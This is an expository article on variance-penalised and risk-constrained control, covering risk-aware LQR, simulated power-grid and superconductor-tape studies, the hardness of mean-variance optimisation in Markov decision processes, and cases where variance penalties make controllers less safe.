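The product QWQ is largest for deviations that are both costly and exposed to noise, so the controller corrects those more strongly.

The second term moves the target. If large shocks mostly push the state upwards, m₃ is positive, and the controller can reduce the predictive variance by keeping x̂ slightly below zero. This is a kind of back-off, but it comes from skew in the noise rather than from a limit.

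The designer can choose the limit ε and let a computer search for the corresponding λ. The search is simple because, as λ rises, the average cost never falls and the predictive variance never rises. If the ordinary LQR controller already meets the limit, λ is zero. If ε is below the lowest value any controller can reach, the problem has no solution.

### A gust of wind, worked through

Tsiamis and colleagues illustrate the method with a flying robot that moves along a line. At each step, the next position is the current position plus the robot's movement plus the wind. Suppose a gust pushes the robot 10 units with probability 0.1, and otherwise there is no wind. The cost is the squared distance from zero, and movement adds nothing to it.

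The average wind is 1 unit per step. The ordinary LQR controller cancels the current deviation and moves one further unit into the wind. This leaves the robot at −1 nine times in ten and at 9 after a gust, with an average squared error of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9

The surprise δ is −1 or 9, so its variance is 9 and its third moment is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 729 = 72. The average cost plus λ times the predictive variance is then

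9 + x̂² + λ(36x̂² + 288x̂ + 576)

and its minimum is at x̂ = −144λ/(1 + 36λ). With λ = 1/36, the penalty on x̂² doubles from 1 to 2, and the controller aims for −2 instead of zero.

| Risk weight λ | Position, no gust | Position after a gust | Average squared error | Worst squared error | Variance of squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 576 |
| 1/36 | −3 | 7 | 13 | 49 | 144 |
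| Unlimited | −5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Tsiamis and colleagues rescale the weight in this example, so the middle row is λ = 0.5 in their notation.

The first move away from risk neutrality is a good trade, because it lowers the worst squared error by 32 and raises the average by only 4. Moving to the extreme lowers the worst by a further 24 but raises the average by 12. The squared error then has no variance, because the robot is always 5 units from where it should be, whether or not there is a gust. On an ordinary step, the squared error is 25 times its risk-neutral value.

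In this example, the setting that eliminates variance also gives the best possible worst case, but only because there are just two kinds of weather. Suppose instead that the wind is calm 90% of the time, pushes the robot 10 units 9% of the time and pushes it 30 units 1% of the time. However large λ becomes, the controller never aims more than about 9 units to the safe side, so the largest gust leaves the robot at 19.8, a squared error of 391. Aiming 13.8 units to the safe side would reduce the worst squared error to 225.

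The shift also depends on the gusts coming from the expected side. If an unforeseen gust pushes the robot 10 units the other way, the squared error is 121 under the ordinary controller, 169 with λ = 1/36 and 225 at the extreme. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes risk-aware control as complementary to *robust control*, which prepares for errors in the model.

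### Stronger corrections and what they cost

Movement carries no penalty in the gust example, so the ordinary controller already corrects every deviation completely, and the variance penalty can only shift the target. The earlier example with R = 1 shows how the variance penalty affects the gain. If the noise is normal with a variance of 9, m₃ is zero and the target does not move. With λ again at 1/36, the state penalty doubles from 1 to 2, and V settles at 2.732 instead of 1.618.

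| Long-run average per step | Ordinary LQR | With the penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each deviation corrected | 62% | 73% | |
| Squared deviation | 10.5 | 9.7 | −8% |
| Squared adjustment | 4.0 | 5.2 | +29% |
| Total LQR cost | 14.6 | 14.9 | +2.3% |
| Predictive variance | 217 | 187 | −14% |

The predictive variance falls by only 14% because 162 of the original 217 comes from the term Var(δ²), which no controller can change. Sain had similarly found that a designer can remove only the part of the variance that depends on where the system is when a shock arrives.

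An ordinary LQR with Q = 2 would produce exactly the same controller as the one with the penalty. More generally, Tsiamis and colleagues point out that their method is equivalent to an ordinary LQR with a larger state penalty and a different target. A designer who had penalised deviations more heavily from the start could have arrived at the same controller without considering variance. The formula is still useful because, in a system with dozens of variables, it is not obvious which deviations to penalise more, or by how much.

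In a larger simulation, Tsiamis and colleagues placed a robot on a flat surface with strong, gusty wind along one axis and weak wind along the other. The original Q gave twice as much weight to position errors along the calm axis, so the ordinary LQR had a higher gain there (0.93) than along the windy axis (0.70). Adding the risk constraint tripled the gain along the windy axis to 2.10 but raised the gain along the calm axis only to 1.12. Over 5,000 steps, large costs became much rarer, although the robot did slightly worse in light wind and used more control effort.

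### When the method applies

The predictive variance is finite only if the shocks have a finite fourth moment, meaning a finite average of the fourth power of their size. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, but some do not. If the probability of a shock larger than s falls in proportion to 1/s³, the shocks have a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, so the predictive variance is infinite whatever the controller does. Operating records alone cannot show whether the fourth moment is finite, because any moment calculated from a finite set of readings is finite.

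When the condition holds and the controller can observe the full state, the usual LQR assumptions guarantee a stable controller for every λ, meaning one that does not amplify deviations indefinitely. Exponential-cost control, an older risk-sensitive method, lacks this guarantee and can fail if the designer sets its risk parameter too high. However, the guarantee applies to the linear model, which assumes that valves and inverters can make any adjustment the controller commands, and a higher λ generally requires larger adjustments. Tsiamis and colleagues suggest adding limits on control effort in future work.

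Real controllers rarely observe the full state, so they estimate it from imperfect sensors. In an ordinary LQR, the gain does not depend on how accurate the estimates are. With the risk constraint, W becomes the covariance of the whole prediction error, including the error in the estimate. Poorer sensors therefore make the controller react more strongly to each estimated deviation. Tsiamis and colleagues proved that this controller is stable when both the disturbances and the sensor errors are normally distributed. For other distributions, they derived a formula that requires quantities that may be hard to calculate, but did not prove stability.

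Their constraint also covers only one step ahead. A shock may push a system off course for an hour, but after the first step the controller can predict much of the remaining cost, so the constraint leaves that part out. Sain's criterion includes it by using the variance of the total cost. Tsiamis and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint might make the controller short-sighted, but a longer horizon might not preserve the quadratic form that makes the problem easy to solve.

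### Tests on simulated power grids

*Model-free Learning for Risk-constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator with Structured Feedback* (Kwon, Ye and colleagues, 2022) applied the risk constraint to frequency control in six simulated microgrids connected in a line. When every microgrid could use information from all the others, the constraint raised the LQR cost slightly and reduced the frequency deviation in a test with random changes in demand. When each could communicate only with its neighbours, the controller still performed well but caused small oscillations.

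Kwon, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) studied a larger grid in a follow-up paper, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-Dominated Power System Controls*. The paper examines *grid-forming inverters*, the power electronics that let solar farms, wind farms and batteries set the grid's voltage and frequency. Conventional generators have traditionally done this job. In a grid that relies heavily on inverters, a sudden change in demand can set off frequency oscillations between distant regions.

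Kwon and colleagues added 10 grid-forming inverters to a standard test grid with 68 connection points (buses) and 16 conventional generators. The controller adjusts the inverters' voltage and power set points every hundredth of a second. Each inverter can receive data only from its own area and neighbouring ones, so many entries of the gain matrix must be zero. The Riccati equation cannot account for this restriction, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to search for good gains. Their algorithm makes small random changes to the gains, simulates the grid and uses the resulting costs to estimate which changes would lower the cost. During training, λ was zero whenever the controller met the risk constraint and jumped to a preset maximum whenever it did not. Partly for this reason, training fluctuated more with the constraint than without it.

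They compared three controllers:

| Controller | How they designed it | Risk constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Standard LQR calculation, ignoring disturbances and communication limits | No |
| Risk-neutral | Reinforcement learning | No |
| Risk-constrained | Reinforcement learning | Yes |

Only the comparison between the risk-constrained and risk-neutral controllers isolates the effect of the constraint. The researchers trained both on a linear approximation of the grid and tested them on a nonlinear simulation, in 100 new scenarios with random changes in demand. The risk-constrained controller had a slightly higher median cost, but its costs had a smaller spread and a smaller gap between the upper quartile and the worst case. In the scenario with the largest changes, it also settled the frequency sooner and with smaller swings.

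This is the pattern the theory predicts, but the study gives little idea of its size. Kwon and colleagues present the costs as box plots and don't report the medians, spreads or worst cases as numbers. They also describe the plots inconsistently. They attribute the higher median and variance to the tests with small disturbances, then explain the difference by the greater variability that large disturbances cause, so the two labels may have been swapped. The worst of 100 scenarios is weak evidence about an event that happens once in 10,000. The formula for predictive variance also assumes that shocks are independent from one time step to the next, but the test disturbances were step changes in demand, which normally persist.

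Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where two of the four authors worked, listed the paper by Kwon and colleagues in January 2026, but the paper reports the same simulations from 2023.

### Penalising abrupt changes

A system can stay close to its set point and still jump about from one step to the next. In a building, for example, occupants may prefer the temperature to change gradually. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware LQR with Temporally Coupled States*, extended the method to costs that link several steps, such as

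x(t)ᵀQx(t) + (x(t) − x(t−1))ᵀQ̄(x(t) − x(t−1))

The second part penalises change since the previous step, with a weight Q̄ that the designer chooses. The constraint on surprises becomes a penalty on the predictive variance of this combined cost. Wei and colleagues combine the recent states into one longer state. The cost is again quadratic in this state, so a Riccati calculation still gives the best controller, and the shocks still need only a finite fourth moment.

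In a simulated test, the controlled object moved on a plane and received occasional jolts in one direction. Raising λ from 0 to 1 and then to 6 reduced both the variation between runs and the movement within each run, but required more control effort. At λ = 6, the object also drifted further from its target. With λ held at 1, a stronger penalty on change shortened the object's path and usually made its position more predictable, but also required more control effort.

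In a preliminary experiment with other settings, raising λ did not consistently narrow the spread of positions. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which applies to the combined cost and not to position alone. An operator who cares about one quantity would need to check it directly.

Another comparison used two controllers that had about the same control effort and penalised changes over the previous nine steps. The risk-neutral controller had no risk penalty, while the risk-averse one had λ = 0.2 and a weaker penalty on change. The risk-neutral controller kept the object's position more predictable after about step 30 of 100. The risk-averse controller generally kept the object's velocity more predictable but let the object drift further from the target.

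## Variance penalties in reinforcement learning

The risk-constrained regulator stays easy to solve because its system is linear and its penalty covers one step at a time. Reinforcement learning must also handle nonlinear systems, such as a grid whose controller opens and closes switches. Researchers usually apply the mean-variance objective, E[G] − λ·Var(G), to the return G of a whole run. Like Sain's criterion, this objective penalizes variance that accumulates over many steps, and the standard method for finding the best policy does not work with it.

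### Why the Bellman equation fails

Researchers model the control loop as a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. For a risk-neutral controller, the highest expected return available from state s, written V(s), satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)] }

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. A computer can solve the equation by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the run. This works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so reward the controller has already collected is a constant that doesn't affect which action is best now.

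Variances do not add so simply. If S stands for whatever happens in the first step, then

Var(G) = E[Var(G | S)] + Var(E[G | S])

The first term is the average variance that remains after the first step. The second is the variance of the average outcome across the ways the first step could go, so it depends on how the controller would have acted if that step had gone differently. The best action after a bad first step therefore depends on what the controller would do after a good one.

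Suppose a controller runs a battery that trades on the power market. In the morning it earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, depending on the weather. In the afternoon it can do nothing, or make a trade that loses 1 or gains 5 with equal probability. The trade earns 2 on average, with a variance of 9. The battery holds the same charge at noon whatever happened in the morning. With λ = 1, the four possible policies score as follows:

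| When the controller trades | Average total | Variance | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5 | 25 | −20 |
| Always | 7 | 34 | −27 |
| Only after a bad morning | 6 | 20.5 | −14.5 |
| Only after a good morning | 6 | 40.5 | −34.5 |

The best plan is to trade only after a bad morning, because the trade raises average earnings on those days and brings them closer to earnings on good days. A policy that observes only the battery's charge cannot follow this plan, because the plan also depends on the morning's earnings.

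If the controller recalculates at noon after a bad morning, only the afternoon's variance counts, because the morning's result is now certain. The trade scores 2 − 9 = −7 and doing nothing scores 0, so the controller drops the trade it had planned. It does nothing after a good morning either, so it never trades. Its average result is lower and its variance higher than if it had kept to the plan.

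This conflict between the original plan and later recalculation is called *time inconsistency*. It matters in practice because many industrial controllers recalculate their plans at every step, so an engineer who tests the original plan is testing a policy that the controller does not follow. Keeping to the original plan also has a drawback. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, note that a controller with unexpectedly high early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance down.

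### How hard the exact problem is

The variance of a given policy's return is fairly easy to calculate, and Sobel derived formulas for it in 1982 for discounted returns. The formulas are quadratic in the transition probabilities, so finding the best policy with them is not a convex problem, and a search can stop at a policy that is only locally best. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, credit Sobel with recognising that standard dynamic programming cannot optimise the trade-off between mean and variance. That left open whether some other fast method could.

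Mannor and Tsitsiklis showed that a fast general method is unlikely to exist. They proved that it is *NP-hard* to decide whether any policy has at least a given mean and at most a given variance. An algorithm that always did this in polynomial time could be used to solve every problem in the large class NP in polynomial time, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

Their proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They turn the list into a control problem. With probability ½, the run ends at once with a total of zero. Otherwise, the controller passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel. For the list 3, 5, 8, the controller can gain 3 and 5 and lose 8, but no choice works for 3, 5, 9. Any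 method that always finds a zero-variance policy when one exists would therefore also solve the splitting problem.

If the controller can remember its accumulated reward, the problem is computationally hard because the rewards can be large numbers, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms that work well when the rewards are small whole numbers. If the controller observes only the time and the current state, as many learned controllers do, the problem stays NP-hard even when every reward is 1, 0 or −1.

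The proof starts from 3SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses. Some runs end at once with a total of zero. In the others, chance selects a clause and the controller picks one of its variables, earning 1 if the clause contains the variable itself and −1 if it contains the negation. The controller must then cancel that reward in the state belonging to the variable. Because it cannot remember which clause it came from, it has to make the same choice there every time, which amounts to setting the variable to true or false. Restricting the controller to policies without memory therefore makes the optimisation harder.

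Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, studied runs that end when the system reaches a goal, rather than after a fixed number of steps. They proved that deciding whether the best value of E[G] − λVar(G) reaches a given threshold is EXPTIME-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve every case, and this conclusion needs no unproved assumption.

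The proof starts from the question of whether a controller can reach the goal with a total of exactly T every time, which earlier work had shown to be EXPTIME-hard. It then adds a coin toss at the start. On heads, the run goes straight to the goal with a total of T, and on tails it continues as in the original problem. With a large enough λ, the best score reaches T only if the controller can also guarantee a total of exactly T after tails.

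For non-negative rewards, they also showed how to compute the best policy using exponential memory. The policy needs to track its accumulated reward only up to a calculable bound, then follows a fixed rule that collects as little further reward as possible. It never needs to act at random.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that a controller under a strict limit on variance can sometimes do better by choosing actions at random. Suppose one action always earns 0, another earns 1 on average with a variance of 1, and the limit is ½. A controller that always takes the same action must take the first, which earns nothing. One that randomly takes the second action 29% of the time also meets the limit and earns 0.29 on average. Operators who dislike unpredictable switching may therefore prefer a penalty to a limit.

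Piribauer and colleagues can solve one useful version of the problem in polynomial time, finding the policy with the lowest variance among those with the highest expected return. They first calculate the best expected return from every state and remove any action that does not achieve it. All the remaining policies have the same expected return, so squared deviations from it add up like an ordinary cost, and dynamic programming works again. This method would choose voltage controller A over B, but only because their average costs are equal.

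The hardness results apply to the worst cases, so the problem may be much easier for a particular grid or plant. They explain why practical methods either find only a locally optimal policy or replace the objective with one that is easier to optimize.

### Practical methods

The oldest approach tracks the *second moment* of the return, E[G²], and uses Var(G) = E[G²] − E[G]². For a fixed policy, with M(s) as the second moment from state s, squaring G = r + γG′ gives a rule that a learner can apply step by step:

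M(s) = r² + 2γr·E[V(s′)] + γ²·E[M(s′)]

Calculating variance by subtracting the squared mean from the second moment can turn small estimation errors into large ones. If the return averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10, the second moment is 1,000,100 and the variance is 100. An error of 0.01% in the second moment is then about as large as the variance.

Tamar and colleagues used policy gradients to maximise the average return while limiting the return's variance. The gradient of the variance includes the average return multiplied by its own gradient. A single run cannot give an unbiased estimate of this product, just as a single reading cannot give a variance. Their algorithm therefore keeps running estimates of the mean and variance, and updates them faster than the policy. They proved that the algorithm converges to a local optimum.

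In a simulated investment problem, the variance limit produced a less risky policy with lower gains. Maximising the ratio of the average to the standard deviation produced a policy that almost never bought the riskier asset. The algorithm updates only at the end of each run, so it is slow when runs are long. Its policy also depends only on the current state, so the algorithm could not learn to trade only after a bad morning unless the designer added the morning's earnings to the state.

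*Actor-critic* algorithms can learn during a run. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second model that estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, added another critic to learn the variance. When a step turns out better or worse than the first critic expected, the difference is

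δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

If Q is accurate, the variance of the return satisfies its own Bellman equation, with γ² in place of γ:

σ(s, a) = E[δ² + γ²σ(s′, a′)]

This avoids subtracting two large numbers, and the algorithm converges to a locally best policy in small, discrete problems. But any error in Q adds to δ², so the second critic's variance estimate can include the first critic's errors. The learning rates also need careful tuning, because the value critic must learn faster than the variance critic, and both faster than the actor. The penalty averages the variance within each starting state, so it doesn't penalize differences between starting states, even if runs that begin in winter go much worse than runs that begin in summer.

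Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, replaced the variance of the return with *reward volatility*, the variance of individual rewards around their average. Reward volatility has a linear Bellman equation, and they derived an update that improves the objective at every step. They tested the method on two financial problems.

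Volatility sets an upper limit on the variance of the return, but the two can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose a run has 100 undiscounted steps. If the rewards alternate between 0 and 10, the volatility is 25, but every run totals 500, so the variance of the total is zero. If the reward is 4 at every step in half of all runs and 6 at every step in the other half, the volatility is only 1, but the totals are 400 or 600, with a variance of 10,000. Volatility therefore suits an operator who wants to avoid abrupt swings, but it does much less to discourage a policy under which some whole months go badly.

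### A finite-horizon algorithm

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, kept the original objective for runs of fixed length. They relied on the fact that the average squared distance from a number y is smallest when y is the mean. The best score is therefore the highest value of

E[G − λ(G − y)²]

over all policies and all values of y. For a fixed y, dynamic programming can find the best policy, provided the state includes the reward collected so far. The algorithm sets y to the current policy's average, finds the best policy for that y, and repeats until nothing changes.

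In the battery example, the policy of never trading has an average of 5. With y = 5, trading after a bad morning scores −16 and doing nothing scores −25. After a good morning, trading scores −46 and doing nothing scores −15. The algorithm therefore switches to a policy of trading only after a bad morning, which raises the average to 6. Another round changes nothing, and the algorithm has found the best policy.

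Xia and Yu proved that the algorithm reaches a local optimum, and that it reaches a global one when the system and its rewards are linear and the sets of states and actions are convex. It always found the global optimum in their portfolio and queueing tests. In a ten-period inventory problem, they tried five starting values of y. All five led to the global optimum when the initial stock was 0 to 4 units. When it was 5 to 10 units, some led to other local optima, although the scores were close.

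The algorithm needs a model of the system and a larger state that includes the accumulated reward. This is manageable for a warehouse with 11 stock levels, but much harder for a grid with thousands of possible configurations. The controller must also keep the original y for the whole run, because resetting it partway through brings back the time inconsistency.

### Replacing the variance critic

Panda and colleagues, who use the variation in the learner's own value estimates instead of a second critic, measure it in one of two ways:

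- *Random scaling* measures how far the estimate Q(s, a) has moved around its running average since training began.
- *Bootstrapping* keeps ten extra copies of the value table. Each copy learns from a random half of the steps, and the variance between the copies serves as the risk estimate.

Either estimate, σ̂, then enters the target towards which the learner adjusts Q:

r + γ·max over a′ of [Q(s′, a′) − λσ̂(s′, a′)]

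Even with a perfect variance estimate, this rule would not maximise E[G] − λVar(G). The variance from each state already includes all later randomness, and the rule subtracts it again at every step. Noise in the final reward of a long run would therefore count many times.

Panda and colleagues first tested the method in Puddle World, a 12-by-12 grid with a reward of 50 at the goal. Rewards in a central zone are random but average the same as elsewhere, so a risk-neutral learner has little reason to avoid it. With random scaling and a weight λ of 0.1, the variance of the return fell 83%, from about 3,000 to 500, while the average return stayed at roughly 35 to 40. In a continuous version, both estimators cut the variance by 40% to 50%. Both matched or beat the variance-critic method in the discrete version and were competitive with it in the continuous one. The researchers tuned λ separately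 for each method because it multiplies a different quantity in each.

### The superconductor case

The manufacturing study concerns superconducting tape. The tape's *critical current* is the most current it can carry without resistance, and manufacturers want it to be high and consistent. Panda and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the critical current, using 58,240 sensor measurements from 970 minutes of production. They then trained controllers to adjust the current and voltage of a simulated heater. They chose the noise in the reward themselves, making it stronger near the heater's limits and after abrupt adjustments. The results therefore describe a simulator built from factory data, and no controller ran the production line.

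With random scaling, the results at each weight were:

| Weight | Average return | Return given up | Standard deviation of return | Standard deviation of critical current, amperes | Average of worst 10% of returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | – | 6.78 | 55.4 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 1.5% | 5.11 | 28.2 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 3.8% | 2.52 | 14.1 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 3.1% | 2.52 | 9.6 | 52.20 |
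| 1 | 58.04 | 1.4% | 4.16 | 21.3 | 53.43 |

A weight of 0.01 cut the variability of the critical current by 74% and the standard deviation of the return by 63%. It also lowered the average critical current from 339.7 to 318.3 amperes. Panda and colleagues call 0.01 the best setting, but a weight of 0.1 looks better on most measures. It gives the same spread of returns, a steadier current, and a higher average return and current, although its worst runs are very slightly worse.

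The controller with a penalty weight of 1 has the highest average return of any penalised controller and the best results in the worst 10% of runs. The paper describes this weight as counterproductive, but an operator concerned mainly with bad runs would choose it despite its larger standard deviation.

With an exact solution, raising the penalty weight λ can never increase the variance of the return. Here the standard deviation rises from 2.52 to 4.16 as λ goes from 0.1 to 1, which also suggests that the learner is not maximising its stated objective. Panda and colleagues attribute the rise to an excessive penalty that pushes the controller towards nearly constant actions. Whatever the cause, an operator could not rely on a higher λ to make returns steadier.

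Bootstrapping was less consistent:

| Weight | Average return | Change in average return | Standard deviation of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.06 | – | 4.48 |
| 0.001 | 57.97 | −1.8% | 4.58 |
| 0.01 | 59.78 | +1.2% | 5.55 |
| 0.1 | 56.74 | −3.9% | 2.52 |
| 1 | 58.62 | −0.7% | 4.13 |

When the penalty weight is zero, the estimators have no effect, so the two controllers should perform alike, but their standard deviations are 6.78 for random scaling and 4.48 for the other method. Both methods reach 2.52 at their best, a reduction of 63% for random scaling and 44% for the other method. Much of random scaling's apparent advantage therefore comes from its higher baseline.

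A likely reason for the gap is that training is itself random. Each row summarises 400 runs, 40 from each of ten separately trained controllers, and the results do not separate variation between controllers from variation between runs of the same controller. A factory would install only one controller, so its operators would experience only the variation between that controller's runs.

The outcome also depended on how strongly each action changed the heater settings. Panda and colleagues tested three strengths and reported their main results for the best one. At the highest strength, the spread of returns fell by only 13% at best.

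### What the estimators measure

The variance of the return is a property of the system under a given policy. It can differ greatly from the variation in a learner's value estimates, which depends on both how noisy the system is and how much the learner still has to learn.

Suppose an action earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The variance of the return is 25, however long training lasts. If each bootstrap copy averages the outcomes in its data, the variance between copies is about 25/n after n trials, which is 0.25 after 100 trials and 0.0025 after 10,000. The copies' estimates all approach the average of 5, so a penalty on the variance between them almost disappears while the risk stays the same.

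Random scaling is closer to the variance of the return, but it can overestimate it. Suppose an action always earns exactly 10, and the learner starts with an estimate of zero and moves a tenth of the way towards each result. The return has no variance, but the random-scaling estimate is about 17 after 100 updates and about 0.27 after 10,000, because it includes the learner's progress from 0 to 10 as variation. Panda and colleagues cap the estimates to limit such early effects.

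When a one-step reward is noisy and the learning rate is fixed, random scaling responds to the noise and settles on average at about a sixth of the reward's variance. This helps explain why it worked in Puddle World, where the noisy zone kept the value estimates moving. In longer tasks, the result also depends on how often the learner visits each state, which can be out of proportion to the state's risk.

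Panda and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They recommend random scaling when randomness in the system dominates, and bootstrapping when the learner's uncertainty does. They also acknowledge that their method may not lead to the same policies as penalising the true variance. Their convergence proof would hold even for a constant penalty unrelated to risk.

An engineer therefore cannot cite the proof or the chosen weight as evidence that a controller's return has low variance. The measured reductions in variance are better evidence because they come from test runs and do not depend on the estimators being right. However, they apply only to the simulators used in those runs.

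Penalising the learner's uncertainty can still be useful because it discourages rarely tried actions, but it gives little protection against a hazard the learner has encountered many times. If a switching action causes a blackout in 1% of runs, the bootstrap copies' estimates of its average value will closely match after a million simulated trials. The penalty then nearly vanishes, and the blackouts continue at the same rate.

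To support a claim about variance, an engineer would need to run the controller intended for use many times, without changing it between runs, and measure the spread of its returns. With 40 runs and normally distributed returns, the typical error in the estimated standard deviation is about 11%.

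## When a variance penalty makes a controller less safe

Because low variance does not guarantee safety, a variance penalty can produce a controller that is more dangerous than a risk-neutral one, even if the designer measures the variance accurately and finds the best policy under the penalized objective.

### Good surprises count as bad

Suppose option A always yields 0, while option B yields 0 or 10 with equal probability. B is never worse than A, and half the time it is better. Its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so with λ = 0.5 its score is

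5 − 0.5 × 25 = −7.5

A scores 0, so the controller chooses A. It would do the same for any λ above 0.2. More generally, an action that yields b with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a mean of pb and a variance of p(1 − p)b². The controller rejects this action whenever λ is greater than 1/((1 − p)b), so for any positive λ, it rejects the action if b is large enough.

The same arithmetic applies to harm. Suppose a broken line will cause 10 hours of outage unless the controller makes a free repair attempt, which works half the time. Without the attempt, the outage is certain and the total is 10. The attempt cuts the average outage to 5 hours but adds a variance penalty of 12.5, for a total of 17.5. The controller minimizes the total, so it leaves the line broken.

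A variance penalty can also make a controller cause an outage after a good start. Suppose a storm causes either 0 or 10 hours of outage early in the week, with equal probability, and any further outage comes only from the controller cutting the power. With λ = 0.5, the policy that minimizes the mean plus λ times the variance does nothing more after a bad start, but cuts the power for 8 hours after a good one. The weekly total is then 8 or 10 hours, with a mean of 9 and a variance of 1. This lowers the objective from 17.5 to 9.5, but customers in the bad week still lose power for 10 hours.

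Piribauer and colleagues proved that such behaviour is unavoidable in a large class of problems. If rewards are never negative, then for every λ above zero there is a level of accumulated reward beyond which every optimal policy must minimise the reward it expects to collect from then on. One of their examples works like a series of coin tosses. The controller earns 1 unit for each head, and the series stops at the first tail. It may then take one more unit for free. With λ = 1, the possible policies include:

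| When the controller takes the free unit | Average total | Variance | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Only if it has earned less than 2 | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| Always | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The second policy scores best, although it doesn't improve the worst runs. Half of all runs end with a total of 1 under both the second and third policies. The second policy gives up reward only in runs that have already gone well.

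Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an even simpler case. A controller first earns 0 or 1 by chance, and can then take a further 1 for certain. If the designer allows no variance, the controller must decline the second reward whenever it has won the first, so that every run totals 1. Always taking the second reward would give 1 or 2. They also warn that a controller may go further and seek losses, but they do not present this as a theorem.

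The theorem of Piribauer and colleagues does not hold when rewards can be negative as well as positive. If the designer counts non-negative costs instead, then by the same proof a controller must minimise further cost once the cost is high, which is what an operator wants. The waste then occurs after lucky starts, as in the storm example. A policy also needs some record of how the run has gone to discard reward in this way. Many learned controllers have no such record, but they can still choose A over B without one.

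### Other ways to measure spread

*Semivariance* is the obvious remedy. It averages the squared distance from the mean, but counts outcomes above the mean as zero. *Mean absolute deviation* averages the plain distance from the mean, without squaring it. *Gini deviation* is half the average distance between two independent runs. All three treat option B less harshly than variance does:

| Measure of spread | Value for option B | Score of B at λ = 0.5 | The controller refuses B if |
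|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 25 | −7.5 | λ > 0.2 |
| Semivariance | 12.5 | −1.25 | λ > 0.4 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 5 | 2.5 | λ > 1 |
| Gini deviation | 2.5 | 3.75 | λ > 2 |

With semivariance, the controller still refuses B at λ = 0.5, because the chance of winning 10 raises the mean to 5 and an outcome of 0 now counts as a shortfall of 5. Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) showed in *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* that no choice of λ avoids this problem in general. For any λ, they construct a system in which half of all runs earn nothing, no matter what the controller does. Taking extra reward in a good run raises the mean, which increases the squared shortfall of the runs that earned nothing, so the best policy under this objective is to decline the extra reward.

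Penalising mean absolute deviation instead of variance solves the problem if λ is at most ½. Baier and colleagues proved that a best policy can then maximise expected reward once its total reward reaches the highest achievable average. Above ½, the best policy in some systems must minimise further reward. Penalising only the shortfalls makes no real difference, because they always make up half of the mean absolute deviation. However, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, which operators may not accept.

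Gini deviation has a similar safe range, up to λ = 1. The average of the worse of two runs equals the mean minus the Gini deviation:

E[min(G₁, G₂)] = E[G] − ½E|G₁ − G₂|

At λ = 1, the controller therefore maximises the average outcome of the worse of two independent runs. Improving some outcomes without worsening any can never lower that average, so the controller has no reason to reject such an improvement.

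*An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed Gini deviation for reinforcement learning for another reason. Unlike variance, Gini deviation grows in proportion to the rewards, so the right penalty weight λ does not depend on the rewards' units. With a variance penalty, large rewards also make learning unstable, because the algorithm has to estimate the average of their squares.

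"An Alternative to Variance: Gini Deviation for Risk-averse Policy Gradient" tests risk-averse methods on a simulated spacecraft that earns 100 for landing safely. Landing on the right-hand side adds a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 90, so a risk-averse controller should land on the left. Three methods that penalised the variance of the return did not learn a reasonable policy. A fourth penalised the variance of individual rewards, which turned the large reward for landing into a negative one, and the spacecraft did not land. The paper's own method, which penalises Gini deviation (another measure of spread) instead of variance, landed on the left more often than a risk-neutral controller did, with a comparable return.

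Each update of the Gini method in this test needed 30 complete runs, which would mean 30 months of grid operation if each run lasted a month. The danger in the tests was frequent random noise, so they give no evidence about rare disasters.

Baier and colleagues also considered a penalty below a fixed threshold t. A run with return G scores

G − λ·max(t − G, 0)

The threshold stays fixed when the average improves, so this objective prefers B to A for every λ and never makes the controller discard reward. The state must include the reward collected so far, up to t, which enlarges the problem. In a test on a network protocol with 18 million states and t = 13, the enlarged model had 240 million states and took about 40 minutes to solve. The designer also has to choose t, but an operator can probably name an unacceptable result more easily than a weight for variance measured in squared minutes.

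### Rare disasters can look like ordinary noise

Gamble P gains or loses 1 with equal probability. Gamble Q loses about 100 once in 10,000 times and otherwise gains about 0.01. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a mean-variance controller ranks them equally for every penalty weight λ. If every outcome of Q shrinks by 1%, its variance falls to 0.98 and the controller ranks it above P, although Q can still lose 99. A controller that took this smaller version of Q every hour would lose 99 about once every 14 months.

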